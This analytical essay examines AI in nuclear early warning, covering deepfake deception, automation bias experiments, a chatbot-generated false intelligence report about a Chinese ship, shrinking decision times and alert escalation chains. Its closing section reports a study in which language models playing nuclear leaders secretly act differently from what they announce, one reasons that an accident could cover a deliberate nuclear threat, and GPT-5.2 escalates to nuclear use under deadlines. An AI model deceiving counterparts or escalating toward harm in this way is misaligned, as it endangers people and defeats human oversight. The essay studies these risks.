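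Johnson describes three ways such deception might happen. A cyberattack could lead each of two rivals to blame the other. False satellite imagery could show one country's mobile missile launchers on the move. Or a fake video of generals planning a first strike could enter the other side's AI-assisted intelligence system. A mild precedent occurred in 2016, when Pakistan's defence minister responded to a fake news story about an Israeli nuclear threat by reminding Israel that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too.

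Detector Media's *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat* summarises a Foreign Affairs article by Erin Dumbacher on the danger of combining deepfakes with automated early warning. In *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, Tucker (2026) quotes a US Special Operations leader who expects AI-enabled deception to make a large war more likely.

Johnson acknowledges that no catalytic nuclear war has happened and that many people think one is unlikely. *Politically unthinkable*, a scholarly critique, objects that scenarios of nuclear use generally ignore the record of real wars and crises involving nuclear states. Johnson's scenarios are open to that objection because they move from a false report to a military strike in a sentence or two. In real crises, leaders have usually looked for more evidence first.

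In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) gave reasons to doubt that a trick by a third party would start a war. He wrote that "accidents do not cause war" and that decisions do, so a trick leads to war only if leaders believe they must strike before they can check the warning. If a country's weapons can survive an attack, its leaders can wait, and its rival, knowing this, has less reason to panic. The two can also tell each other that they suspect a trick. These reasons are less reassuring when rivals fear losing their weapons in a first strike. Schelling also warned that once both sides had gone on alert, neither would want to stand down first and further false alarms would be more likely.

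A fake video also produces no heat signature or radar echo, so it can only make leaders expect an attack. In the illustration, suppose a fake convinces leaders for a week that the chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 per day. If a single sensor then raised an accidental alarm, they would think the alarm was 91% likely to be true, when the actual probability was still 2.6%. But the chance of such an alarm in that week is only about 0.07%, or 0.7% if tension raised the false-alarm rate tenfold. The risk is greater if leaders would act on intelligence reports alone, as in Johnson's example of the missile launchers.

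A third party that used a real missile would struggle to stay hidden. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that an attacker would be unlikely to escape blame because of launch-detection satellites and nuclear forensics, though it warns that AI might change this. Cyberattacks are harder to trace than missile launches.

Smaller wars could also draw in great powers without anyone planning it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges it "somewhat likely" that AI will increase this danger, partly because disinformation makes it harder for governments to communicate in a crisis. It leaves some strong counterarguments unresolved, including that governments defused tense crises during the Cold War and that AI may help them do so again. Deception that worsens an existing crisis seems a more realistic danger than a third party starting a nuclear war when there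 is no crisis.

### The cost of fooling several sensors

The best defence is to force a deceiver to fool several kinds of sensor at once. Suppose that in the illustration someone tries to fake an attack once every ten years and has a 10% chance of fooling each kind of sensor, independently of the others.

| Sensor types that must agree (illustration) | Fakes that fool them all | Chance that an alarm is true | Attacks missed |
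|---|---|---|---|
| One | one in 100 years | 2% | 1% |
| Two | one in 1,000 years | 49% | 2% |
| Three | one in 10,000 years | 91% | 3% |

The gain depends on the deceiver having to fool each sensor separately. An intruder who inserted false data where all the feeds meet would need to succeed only once, and could deliberately cause the kind of false alarm that NORAD's test data caused by accident in 1979.

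Requiring sensors to agree before raising an alarm also makes it easier to hide an attack, because an opponent can prevent the alarm by blinding one sensor. Nuño and Standley describe a version of this problem, which insiders call "the silent sensor syndrome", in the US system for detecting nuclear explosions. When the ground software waits for several sensors to agree, it becomes less likely to report a real explosion.

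AI may help expose deception as well as create it, because software that compares sources to find a faulty chip could find a fake in the same way. A deceiver may also face a trade-off between effectiveness and stealth. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) explains that radar images contain little information, so effective tampering tends to require more noticeable changes. A Nuclear Threat Initiative study of AI and nuclear security (2025) lists greater confidence in warning among the opportunities and new pathways to nuclear escalation among the risks.

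But software that detects fakes also has a base-rate problem. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the images reaching an intelligence agency is fake, and that the software catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine images. About 98% of the images it flags would be genuine. An agency that discarded every flagged image would lose more than 50 genuine images for every fake it removed, and one of them might show an attack being prepared. A flag is a good reason to take another picture with a different sensor, if there is time.

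## Whether people catch a machine's false alarms

Governments that promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons rely on someone to notice when a machine is wrong. Statistically, a person who reviews an alarm is a second test, like the radar that checks a satellite's warning. The review helps only if the person can tell false alarms from true ones and does not make the same mistakes as the machine.

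### The officer as a second test

In the illustration, the machine's alarm is 2.6% likely to be true. Suppose an officer decides which alarms to forward to the country's leaders. If the officer forwards 95% of true alarms and 10% of false ones, the likelihood ratio is 9.5, so the alarms that reach the leaders are about 20% likely to be true.

| Officer (illustration) | False alarms stopped | True alarms forwarded | Chance that a forwarded alarm is true | Attacks that leaders hear about |
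|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 2.6% | 99% |
| Careful | 90% | 95% | 20% | 94% |
| Deferential | 30% | 95% | 3.5% | 94% |
| Weary | 98% | 60% | 45% | 59% |

The deferential officer adds almost nothing, although on paper this is the same human check that the careful officer provides. The weary officer has seen too many false alarms and dismisses nearly everything. The alarms this officer passes on would be the most believable of all, but leaders would receive no warning of four in ten attacks. An officer who stopped half of all alarms at random would reduce the number of calls to leaders without making the remaining alarms any more believable.

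The careful officer's 90% catch rate also depends on which false alarms the machine produces. Suppose four-fifths of them have obvious causes, such as solar glare, and the officer recognises every one. The rest look convincing, and the officer stops half of those, for a total of 90%. Developers then train the software to recognise the obvious causes. The machine's false alarms fall by 80%, and each alarm now has a 12% chance of being true.

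But the officer now sees only the convincing false alarms and stops just half of them. A forwarded alarm is still about 20% likely to be true, because the software now removes the false alarms that the officer used to catch easily. A leader who assumed that the officer still stopped 90% of false alarms would put the chance at 56%. After every upgrade, an organisation would have to retest its officers on the alarms that the new machine raises.

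Officers also need evidence to check a warning against. In 1979 and 1980, they could see from the raw sensor data that no missiles were coming. An officer who receives only a fused score has no such evidence and can do little more than agree with the score or guess.

The "safety net" alerts in PRAIM, the German breast-screening study, provide a rare measurement of how well experts filter a machine's alarms. If every alert the radiologists rejected was false, they stopped 57% of the false alerts and raised the share of true alerts among those left from 9% to 19%. They did worse if some of the rejected alerts were right. Even at best, the radiologists fall between the careful officer and the deferential one, although they could examine the image themselves and did not have to decide under threat of a missile attack.

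### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms: errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong guidance, for example by forwarding a false alarm, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert.

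Researchers who study alarms make a similar distinction between compliance, or acting when the machine raises an alarm, and reliance, or carrying on with other work when it stays silent. Too much compliance leads to errors of commission, and too much reliance leads to errors of omission. The cry-wolf effect is a loss of compliance in which people who have experienced many false alarms ignore later alarms or respond to them late.

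The machine's record shapes which of these failures is likely.

| Machine's record | What operators learn | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Many false alarms | An alarm usually means nothing | They ignore a true alarm or respond late |
| Many missed events | Silence is no guarantee of safety | They keep checking the raw data and neglect other work |
| Hardly any errors | The machine is right | They accept a false alarm or overlook a miss |

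These patterns can overlap. Someone who has stopped believing a machine's alarms may well distrust its silence too.

The illustrative system is so reliable that an officer working with it would probably never see a false alarm in a whole career, only thousands of days on which it correctly gave no alarm. If an alarm then came, that experience would give the officer no reason to doubt it, yet there would be a 97% chance that it was false. People learn from the number of false alarms they have seen, but the chance that an alarm is true depends on the share of alarms that are false. With ordinary equipment, a low number usually goes with a low share, but when the event is very rare, a system can give very few false alarms even though most of its alarms are false.

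Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when a machine was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The experiments did not concern nuclear attack, but the mechanism seems likely to carry over, because people get no practice in catching errors when a machine never makes them.

By contrast, NORAD's officers were conferring on possible threats about five times a week by 1983, never because of a real attack. That is enough to teach people to expect alarms to be false. People in the same organisation could therefore dismiss its lesser alarms (the cry-wolf effect) but trust too readily the rare alarm that looks like a real attack (automation bias).

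The cry-wolf effect can outweigh the benefit of a more sensitive machine. In the illustration, lowering the threshold enough to raise the hit rate from 99% to 99.9% also makes false alarms much more frequent. Suppose the extra false alarms make the careful officer slightly more dismissive, so that they forward 90% of true alarms instead of 95%. Leaders would then learn of about 90% of attacks, down from 94%.

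People also reject correct advice from machines. Algorithm aversion means trusting one's own judgement over a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, writing that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

The US Army's Patriot missile system shows the danger of relying too much on automation. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two Patriot accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Failures in the system's automated tracking and in its identification of friend and enemy contributed to both, as did an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Because this was established practice, the accidents were not only the result of individual soldiers trusting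 the machine too much. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with whoever wrote them.

### Following advice about an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults for automation bias, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used features such as the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which the features were partly or fully hidden and they had ten or seven seconds to answer.

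In most rounds, a "team member" then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied three things about this adviser:

- whether it was an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- whether it had undergone extensive testing and training or was still in testing
- whether its advice was right

The main finding is that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. They did so 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

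Other influences were fairly small. After AI advice, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch answers in the harder rounds, and about 1.7 points more likely if the AI had been extensively tested. They were about one point less likely to switch for each practice round they had answered correctly. They were most willing to follow a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in testing, they preferred the AI.

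The curve shows how readily people take advice. It doesn't measure how often they make mistakes, because taking advice can also mean replacing a wrong answer with a right one. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing between two options. For a person who is guessing, taking advice from a tested system is quite reasonable.

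Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and looked at mistakes directly. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. They tested for automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer.

| Result | West Point cadets | Matched public |
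|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were right | 77% | 52% |
| Trials in which people followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials counted as algorithm aversion | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The figures for estimated chance adjust for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI, and background with AI. They are more useful here than the raw percentages in the row above, which appear to be shares of all trials, including those in which the AI was right.

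The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice, and chance is an unlikely explanation. But the cadets made only 20 such errors, and their adjusted rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 12%. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were much better at the task to begin with, and a statistical adjustment may not fully remove that advantage. They also took the survey in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

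When Kahn and colleagues analyzed cadets and the public separately, background in AI, trust in AI and practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice. The earlier curve therefore did not reappear for actual mistakes, although this sample was much smaller. Cadets switched 6.5% of the time for an AI and 6.1% for a human analyst, and the public switched 12.1% and 11.1% of the time. Neither difference was significant, so some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to a colleague.

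The cadets did respond to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when it was labeled as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was not, while the public responded almost the same way to both. The cadets' response is encouraging, but their caution depended on the label being honest. A contractor that overstated how well it had tested a warning system would mislead the people who respond to such labels.

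Cadets were no less prone to algorithm aversion than the public, although Kahn and colleagues had expected military training to reduce it. The rate of about 45% is probably an overestimate for both groups. The number of trials almost exactly matches what one would expect if the comparison covered every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Participants who were right and kept their answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected good advice. The same problem would make the figures for automation bias too low, since wrong advice can't mislead someone who was already wrong.

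### From the experiments to a warning centre

Taken at face value, these results suggest that cadets, who follow wrong advice 8% of the time, would stop 92% of false alarms, about as many as the careful officer in the illustration. The young people from the general public would stop 82%. There are good reasons to expect a real warning centre to stop fewer.

Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, so they had a view of their own to defend. PRAIM's safety net also came only after the radiologist's own reading. In attack warning, the alarm normally comes first, and an officer usually learns from it that something is happening, then examines the data with the alarm already in mind. Neither study measured how often people accept a false alarm in that order.

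In the rounds that Kahn and colleagues analysed, participants could also see the features that distinguished friend from enemy, and a guide explained them. No such guide exists for a nuclear attack, since nobody has seen one.

The advice was wrong about half the time, so participants had many chances to notice that the adviser was unreliable. The illustrative system would give an officer no such chances. But the participants had nothing at stake except a small bonus mark in the cadets' course. Fear of starting a war might make an officer far more careful than a student with seven seconds to identify an aircraft. Petrov's decision in 1983 to report an alarm as false is the best-known example of an officer catching a false alarm, but one case can't show how often officers would do so.

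Neither experiment could measure errors of omission, because no one had a chance to correct a machine that gave no alarm. In attack warning, such an error would be overlooking a real attack because the screen is clear.

### The intelligence report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN disclosed on 18 September that the report was false and that an AI chatbot had produced its central claim. The report was a false alarm about a rare and dangerous event, though not a warning of attack, and it spread far before anyone caught the error.

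An analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which quotes CNN, the chatbot "fused together open-source intelligence with secret signals intelligence", meaning public information and intercepted communications. It then wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear-weapon components. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the analyst did not catch the mistake.

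The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it up the chain of command. In *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, Schuler (2026) writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Commanders treated it as accurate and began preparing to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board, and military aircraft took off.

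Just before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report. They found that AI had generated it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage. CNN could not establish what it was carrying.

Nearly all of this comes from four people CNN did not name. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), not all four vouched for every part.

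| Claim | Unnamed sources behind it |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

The Pentagon has not supplied the missing details. Raw Story writes that the Pentagon and the special operations command declined to comment to CNN, while Schuler writes that they did not respond. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

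Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that in their letter they also raise an American strike on Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. The letter does not independently confirm the ship incident, because it cites the public reporting and refers only to "potential AI-hallucination".

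The outline is credible because four people described the interception plans and nobody has publicly denied them. The "almost started a war" claim is much weaker because it is one person's opinion about what China would have done after a boarding. The Maritime Executive considered only "a significant diplomatic incident" nearly certain.

### Automation bias or poor analysis

The analyst's part in the ship incident looks like automation bias, because a person accepted a machine's conclusion and passed it on. It would be an error of commission in Kahn and colleagues' terms. But an accusation that a Chinese ship is carrying nuclear-weapon components needs corroboration whoever makes it, so accepting the claim from a junior colleague would also have been poor analysis. The public accounts don't show whether the analyst would have checked the same claim more carefully if a person had made it,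 so we can't tell whether automation bias in particular was to blame. In the aircraft experiments, people deferred to human analysts nearly as often as to AI.

Officials discovered the AI's role only when they examined the report, so the commanders who had acted on it were apparently trusting an analyst and a familiar format. Their mistake differs from automation bias in the usual sense, which requires people to know that they are dealing with a machine. Training commanders to be more sceptical of AI would not have helped, because the report did not look like AI output.

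The standard report format hid how little checking had taken place. The chatbot had drawn on both public information and secret intercepts, but a single model had interpreted all of it. The analyst then added a name and a layout, apparently without making a second judgement, so in the terms of the illustration the human check had a likelihood ratio close to 1. A commander reading the report could still reasonably assume that an analyst had weighed several pieces of evidence.

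The low base rate of ships carrying nuclear-weapon components should also have prompted doubt. Suppose that 1 ship in 10,000 carries them and that a chatbot wrongly reports them on 1 harmless ship in 1,000 (both figures are invented). Even if the chatbot caught every real case, only about 9% of its reports would be true. The war with Iran may have made such a cargo more likely, but it probably also made people more willing to believe a report of one.

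Going back to the underlying intelligence exposed the false report, but the reliability of that check depends on what prompted it. If officials always examine the evidence before a boarding, the procedure worked, though very late. If someone checked only because they happened to be suspicious, the next false report might get through.

According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets. Schuler reports that different organisations use different systems and safety procedures. Nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports the military produces, how many are wrong or how many of those an analyst stops, so one can't tell from this incident how often analysts catch such errors, or how far to believe the next such report.

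## Shorter decision times and escalation

The US military called off the boarding of the Chinese ship because officials had time to examine the intelligence behind the report. Officers warned of an attack have only minutes for such checks, and faster weapons could leave them fewer. With less time, they have weaker evidence about whether each alarm is real, and an opponent who sees their forces go on alert has less time to find out why.

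### From launch to the president's decision

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States from Russia, but a president has only a small part of that time to decide how to respond. Decision time is the interval between the first alarm and the last moment at which a chosen response is still possible. If the response is to launch American land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them, that moment comes well before impact. The National Security Archive (2019) cites a 1975 RAND report, which estimated that the American missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president decided to launch.

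The Nuclear Threat Initiative divides the time differently. US launch procedures take two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine-based ones, which leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes, respectively, for the warning crews, the commanders and the president together.

Much of that time passes before the president hears anything. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis subtracts the time needed to confirm an attack and launch the missiles, and finds that the president has two to three minutes at best to weigh the options. In The Japan Times (2017), the former launch officer Bruce Blair put the figure at no more than ten minutes. The two estimates probably allow different amounts of time for assessment and briefing. The order also takes time, because senior officers join a "decision conference" to authenticate it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

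Submarines can shorten the time available for a decision. Wikipedia's *Launch on warning* describes how missiles fired from a submarine at close range, on a flattened path, arrive within minutes. They could land before the president has been fully briefed.

Officials have disagreed for decades about how much a government can do in such a short time. The radars of the early 1960s were expected to give 15 minutes' warning. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a senator in 1961 that this was enough time to assess the warning, hold an emergency conference with the president, send the order, and launch all the bombers on alert and some of the missiles. A slightly earlier study for the National Security Council cast much more doubt on what could be done in 15 minutes, according to the National Security Archive.

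### Why governments plan to launch on warning

The appeal of launch on warning, or firing before any enemy warhead lands, comes from missiles in fixed silos, which an enemy can find and destroy. Harold Brown, later President Carter's defense secretary, argued in 1970 that the possibility of a prompt launch would make a Soviet attack on those silos "relatively risky and unattractive". (American officials often say "launch under attack" instead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically, although some commanders used "launch under attack" for a slightly later launch, after confirmation.)

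The strongest objections came from inside the government. The National Security Council study noted that missiles, unlike bombers, cannot be recalled, and called it "essential" not to launch them on a false warning. In autumn 1979, William Odom, the White House aide who had received one of that year's false alarms, wrote that warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that American missiles were under attack. He added that the retaliatory strike would hit empty Soviet silos. Another critique from the Carter administration accepted that a president could decide within a few minutes but argued that policy should not require it.

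Brown and Odom were partly talking about different things. Deterrence depends on what the enemy thinks a president might do, while the danger of a false alarm depends on what the president would actually do. President Reagan's directive on nuclear planning was meant to preserve deterrence without that danger. It said the United States would not rely on launch on warning "in an irrevocable manner", but should leave Soviet planners very unsure how it would respond. However, keeping the option open means keeping missiles ready to fire within minutes, so even a president who never intended to use it would face the same deadline.

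George W. Bush criticised this readiness as a candidate, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack, but neither changed the posture. Remarks by Vladimir Putin in 2018 strongly suggest that Russia has a similar posture.

### Time saved and time lost

Claims that AI "speeds up" nuclear decisions can refer to opposite changes. AI may finish the processing sooner, which leaves more time for checking. Or the deadline itself may come sooner, because weapons are faster or because leaders expect the opponent to strike earlier. A simple sum shows the difference:

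time left for the president = flight time − delay before the first alarm − assessment and briefing − time needed to launch

The 30-minute flight and the seven minutes for launching in the next table come from the figures above. The other numbers are invented.

| Situation (illustration) | Flight | First alarm | Assessment and briefing | Launch | Left for the president |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 min | 2 min | 15 min | 7 min | 6 min |
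| AI speeds up assessment | 30 min | 2 min | 10 min | 7 min | 11 min |
| Warheads arrive sooner | 20 min | 2 min | 15 min | 7 min | none |
| Both | 20 min | 2 min | 10 min | 7 min | 1 min |

In the second row, AI nearly doubles the president's time to decide. Officers could instead spend the extra five minutes rechecking the radar data. The gain disappears if commanders ask for a decision five minutes earlier.

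*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) sets out both sides of this argument. Optimists expect AI to provide earlier and more accurate warning, which would give leaders more time. Others point to hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones, all of which could shorten the time to respond. Lowther and McGiffin concluded in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. Such a system would respond faster because no person would first check whether the warning was real.

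A deadline can also come earlier without any change in missile speed. An attacker could explode warheads high above the silos every minute or so to disrupt a launch, a tactic that Wikipedia calls "X-ray pin-down". A leader who feared this would want to fire before the first explosion, even if the main attack were still 20 minutes away. Fear of losing the command system has a similar effect. In war games that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, some teams of officers, officials and academics had a way to hack their opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of those teams launched a nuclear attack.

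Faster processing on one side can leave the other with less time to decide. If Russia believes that new software lets the United States decide in five minutes instead of fifteen, it may plan for an American launch ten minutes sooner. Both governments could then buy faster systems and end up with no more time to check warnings than before. Whether this happens probably depends more on what each government believes about the other than on the speed of the software.

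### What less time does to accuracy

Suppose a warning system takes n readings one after another. Each is on average δ higher during an attack than without one, and random noise with a standard deviation of σ pushes it up or down. When the system adds the readings together, the gap between attack and no attack grows to nδ. The noise grows only to σ√n, because independent errors partly cancel out. Discriminability is the gap divided by the noise:

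d′ = nδ ÷ (σ√n) = √n × (δ ÷ σ)

If readings arrive at a steady pace, d′ therefore grows with the square root of time. Halving the time divides d′ by about 1.41, which lowers it from 6.05 to 4.27 in the running illustration. If the designers keep the hit rate at 99%, the false-alarm rate then rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 39 per day.

| Time available (illustration, hit rate 99%) | d′ | False-alarm rate per day | Alarm true on a quiet day | Alarm true in an acute crisis |
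|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 6.05 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.6% | 91% |
| 90% | 5.74 | 1 in 3,100 | 0.8% | 75% |
| 75% | 5.24 | 1 in 550 | 0.15% | 35% |
| 50% | 4.27 | 1 in 39 | 0.01% | 4% |

The last column is the worrying one. In a crisis, when the chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 per day, an alarm is probably true if the system has its full time, but probably false if that time is cut by a quarter. Leaders who had learned to trust the system might not know that its alarms had become less reliable.

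Designers could accept more misses instead. With half the time and the original false-alarm rate, the hit rate would fall to 71%, and an alarm in a crisis would still be true about 88% of the time. A government that fears a missed attack most is unlikely to choose this.

AI could offset the loss if it extracted more information from each minute of data. To halve the time without losing accuracy, it would have to raise the d′ achieved in a given time by 41%, which is a large improvement for a sensor that already works well.

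The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Evidence arrives steadily, and every minute is as informative as the last.
- The errors in different readings are independent.
- Both sets of readings follow normal curves of equal width.
- The designers move the threshold to keep the hit rate constant.

The first is plainly false for missile warning. The satellite's evidence comes early and the radar's several minutes later, so the effect of losing three minutes depends on when they are lost. If the deadline falls just before the radar reports, the decision has to be made on the satellite's evidence alone. In the illustration, the alarm is then 2.6% likely to be true, compared with 99.6% when two independent sensors agree. Losing three minutes after both have reported might matter very little.

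The errors are also unlikely to be independent. Sunlight in a detector or test data in a live computer can distort every reading in the same way for as long as the fault lasts. If a share ρ of the variance in each reading's error is common to all of them, d′ cannot exceed the value for a single reading divided by √ρ, however long the system waits. If ρ is 4%, the limit is five times the single-reading value. A shorter decision time therefore does less harm than the table suggests, because waiting helps less unless someone uses the time to consult a different source. Officers did this during the November 1979 alarm and settled it in about six minutes.

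### Too much information for the time available

The square-root calculation assumes that evidence is useful once it arrives, but a person still has to take it in. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that present-day AI is dangerous because warnings, images and interpretations can now reach leaders faster than anyone can digest them. Some will be false, and even accurate ones can mislead without context. In one of their examples, AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving during an exercise, and a worried official takes the movement for possible preparation.

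To illustrate the overload argument, suppose a leader has six minutes and 60 reports are waiting, each of which takes a minute to read. If only one of them shows that the alarm is false, a leader who picks reports at random has a 10% chance of reading it. Software that ranked the reports well could raise that chance to nearly 100%, while software that summarised them badly could leave the crucial report out. More information is harmful here only if nobody sorts it properly, so the argument supports using good software as much as it counts against using AI.

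Slovic and Lin also rely on "psychic numbing", in which feelings fail to keep pace with the number of people harmed. They describe an experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults, which *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports in full. Participants imagined a ground war with Iran. The United States could win it, but a nuclear strike on a city would end it sooner and without further American troop deaths. Some participants read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and others that it would kill 2 million.

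| Support for a nuclear strike | 100,000 deaths | 2 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Each group saw one option | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| Participants later saw both options together | about 35% | 5.1% |

(The 35% is what remains of the 40% who supported either strike in the comparison.) Seeing both options made people reject the larger strike but also made the smaller one look more acceptable.

In the threshold formula, numbing would make a mistaken launch seem less harmful. A leader who considered a mistaken launch and a missed attack equally bad would fire only if an attack were more likely than not. If a mistaken launch felt only a twentieth as bad, the same leader would fire at a probability of about 5%. Better warning data would not correct this lower threshold, which supports Slovic and Lin's point that accuracy alone isn't enough.

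The survey is weaker evidence for the claim about speed. It varied the death toll and the set of options, not the time available or the amount of information, and its participants were considering a deliberate strike in a conventional war. It is reasonable to guess that overload makes numbing worse, but the survey did not test this.

A workshop by the European Leadership Network (2026) came closer to the setting of a real crisis. Military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers worked through a prototype simulation with uncertain information and AI-assisted advice, then reflected on how both had affected their judgement. Their reflections can suggest what to test next but don't measure how many more mistakes people make with half the time. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that AI decision support may push leaders towards aggression by speeding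 up decisions to use force.

### How one alert can cause another

When a false alarm leads a country to put its forces on alert, its opponent sees the alert and has to judge whether an attack is coming. Suppose a country would go visibly on alert before 90% of attacks, and also on 1 in 1,000 days when it plans none. Its alert then has a likelihood ratio of 900. On a quiet day in the illustration, seeing the alert should raise the opponent's estimate of the chance of attack from 1 in 365,000 to about 1 in 400, and in an acute crisis from 1 in 1,000 to 47%.

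These figures assume that the other side's alert began independently. If it is a reply to one's own alert, it is much weaker evidence of an attack. Let r be the probability that one's own alert provokes a harmless alert by the other side. The likelihood ratio of the reply is then 0.9 ÷ r, which is 1.8 if r is 0.5. If r is 0.9, the ratio is 1 and the reply is no evidence of an attack. With r at 0.5, an officer who missed the connection during a crisis would put the chance of attack at 47% when it was about 0.2%. The headquarters of the Soviet RYAN programme made a similar mistake with the alarming reports it had demanded.

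If each reply can provoke another with the same probability, the expected number of alerts, counting the first, is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

| Chance that an alert provokes another (r) | Expected number of alerts | Chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |

As r rises, the expected number of alerts in the chain grows slowly at first and then very fast, so a small change in r matters most when r is already high. Reducing r from 0.9 to 0.8 removes five expected alerts, while reducing it from 0.5 to 0.4 removes a third of one. Shorter decision times would probably raise r, because officers who don't have time to find out why the other side has gone on alert may go on alert themselves as a precaution.

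The few well-documented cases suggest a low value. Public accounts record no Soviet alert in response to the American precautions of November 1979 or of 3 and 6 June 1980. The Able Archer 83 exercise provoked a Soviet alert, but the escalation stopped when American officers did not respond with an alert of their own.

That makes one reply in five opportunities, if the exercise counts as an alert. Barrett and colleagues' method for rare events gives an average estimate of 2 in 7, or 0.29, so the expected chain is only 1.4 alerts long.

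Five cases are too few to support much confidence, however, and they are not a representative sample. The American precautions of 1979 and 1980 were brief, and Moscow may not have noticed them. If a chain had ended in nuclear war, few people would have survived to record it. The model also assumes that r stays the same from step to step, but r could fall if leaders telephone each other or rise if each alert is more threatening than the last. The number of alerts is also not a probability of war, since forces can go on alert many times without firing.

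Automated systems have already produced fast chains of reactions in financial markets. In the 2010 "flash crash", which Schwartz and Horowitz mention, automated trading systems wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes, and the market then recovered. Automated alerts can be more dangerous than human ones even if their r is no higher, because they can follow one another faster. If ten alerts come a minute apart instead of an hour apart, there are nine minutes rather than nine hours in which to make a phone call.

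### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how language models behave when a crisis has a deadline. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action that could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

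The simulation also included accidents, in which it occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and informed only that player. This happened at least once in 86% of the games, and opponents could not tell the accidents from deliberate escalation. One model's reasoning included the idea that its accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. If a false alarm led to a real alert, an opponent would have the same difficulty telling whether the escalation was deliberate.

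Nine games were open-ended and twelve had a deadline. GPT-5.2 changed the most:

| GPT-5.2 | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won | 0% | 75% |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
| Games that reached all-out nuclear war through its moves | none | two |

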